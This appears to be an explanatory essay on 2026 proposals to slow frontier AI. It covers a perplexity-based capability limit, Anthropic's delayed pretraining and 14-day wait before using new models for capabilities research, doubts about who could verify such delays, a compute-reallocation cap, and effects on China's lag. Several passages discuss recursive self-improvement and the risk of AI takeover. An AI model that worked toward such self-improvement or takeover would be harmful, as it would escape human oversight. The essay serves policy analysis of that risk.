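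The proposal still lacks most of the details a rule would need. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. He also did not specify the milestone, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters on the missing limit and date, and adds that the plan leaves enforcement unresolved. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the first limit would constrain OpenAI's next model or only the one after it.

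### A limit on pace

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, raises a different worry, that AI may improve faster than companies can secure it and governments can respond, whatever level it has reached. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of outside evaluators.

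In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress and later restarts it, perhaps in a worse position. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as security and public institutions catch up. He thinks governments will try pacing sooner or later, but complains that nobody knows what it would consist of.

On 30 November Amodei gave some details in a second essay. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He also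 wants the law to require risk assessments before training and internal use, and to let a regulator block a dangerous model.

The waiting period directly limits recursive self-improvement. It would slow AI research only a little in normal times but a great deal in an intelligence explosion, because the wait takes up more of the time between models when they arrive faster. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps it from using the newest one for about 8% of that time, and a 90-day wait for about half. If research sped up and a new model came every two months, a 90-day wait would last longer than the interval between models, so no model could help build its immediate successor.

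#### Who could check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the public has only Anthropic's word for the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares were listed, that it had put off a training run for more than a month. It also decides for itself when its security is good enough and what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example on the way, and so encourages others to race too.

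These objections are strong against a voluntary delay by one company but weaker against the law Amodei proposes, because independent experts with the same access as employees could see both the plans and the training runs. The exemption would still have to be defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count all of a company's work as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research, and would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let harmful work through.

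Their definition would suit a plan to limit computing power instead of time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have auditors verify the figures, and move computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of the total to 19%. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

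The American government has not adopted any of these plans. In September it and six technology companies reached the White House Accord, which the Associated Press described as a way for the companies to "self-police". Altman sees a discussion of perplexity as a way to carry out the accord, since the companies agreed to establish safety standards, but the accord is voluntary.

#### Would China take the lead?

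The most common political objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will carry on and overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese companies learn from American models' answers, published ideas and leaks, so if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to learn from and slow down too.

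Giving up computing power may also set a company back less than it seems, because each step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that gives up three quarters of its research computing loses about seven months of growth. But the loss would increase over time, because the company would also run fewer experiments and find better algorithms more slowly.

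ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead kept building at full speed but waited longer to release new models, the lead would probably survive, though AI would advance just as quickly inside the companies. The conclusion about computing power is less certain. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to cause a delay of a full year, nearly twice China's present lag, so the American lead would survive only if Chinese companies slowed down a great deal once they had less to copy.
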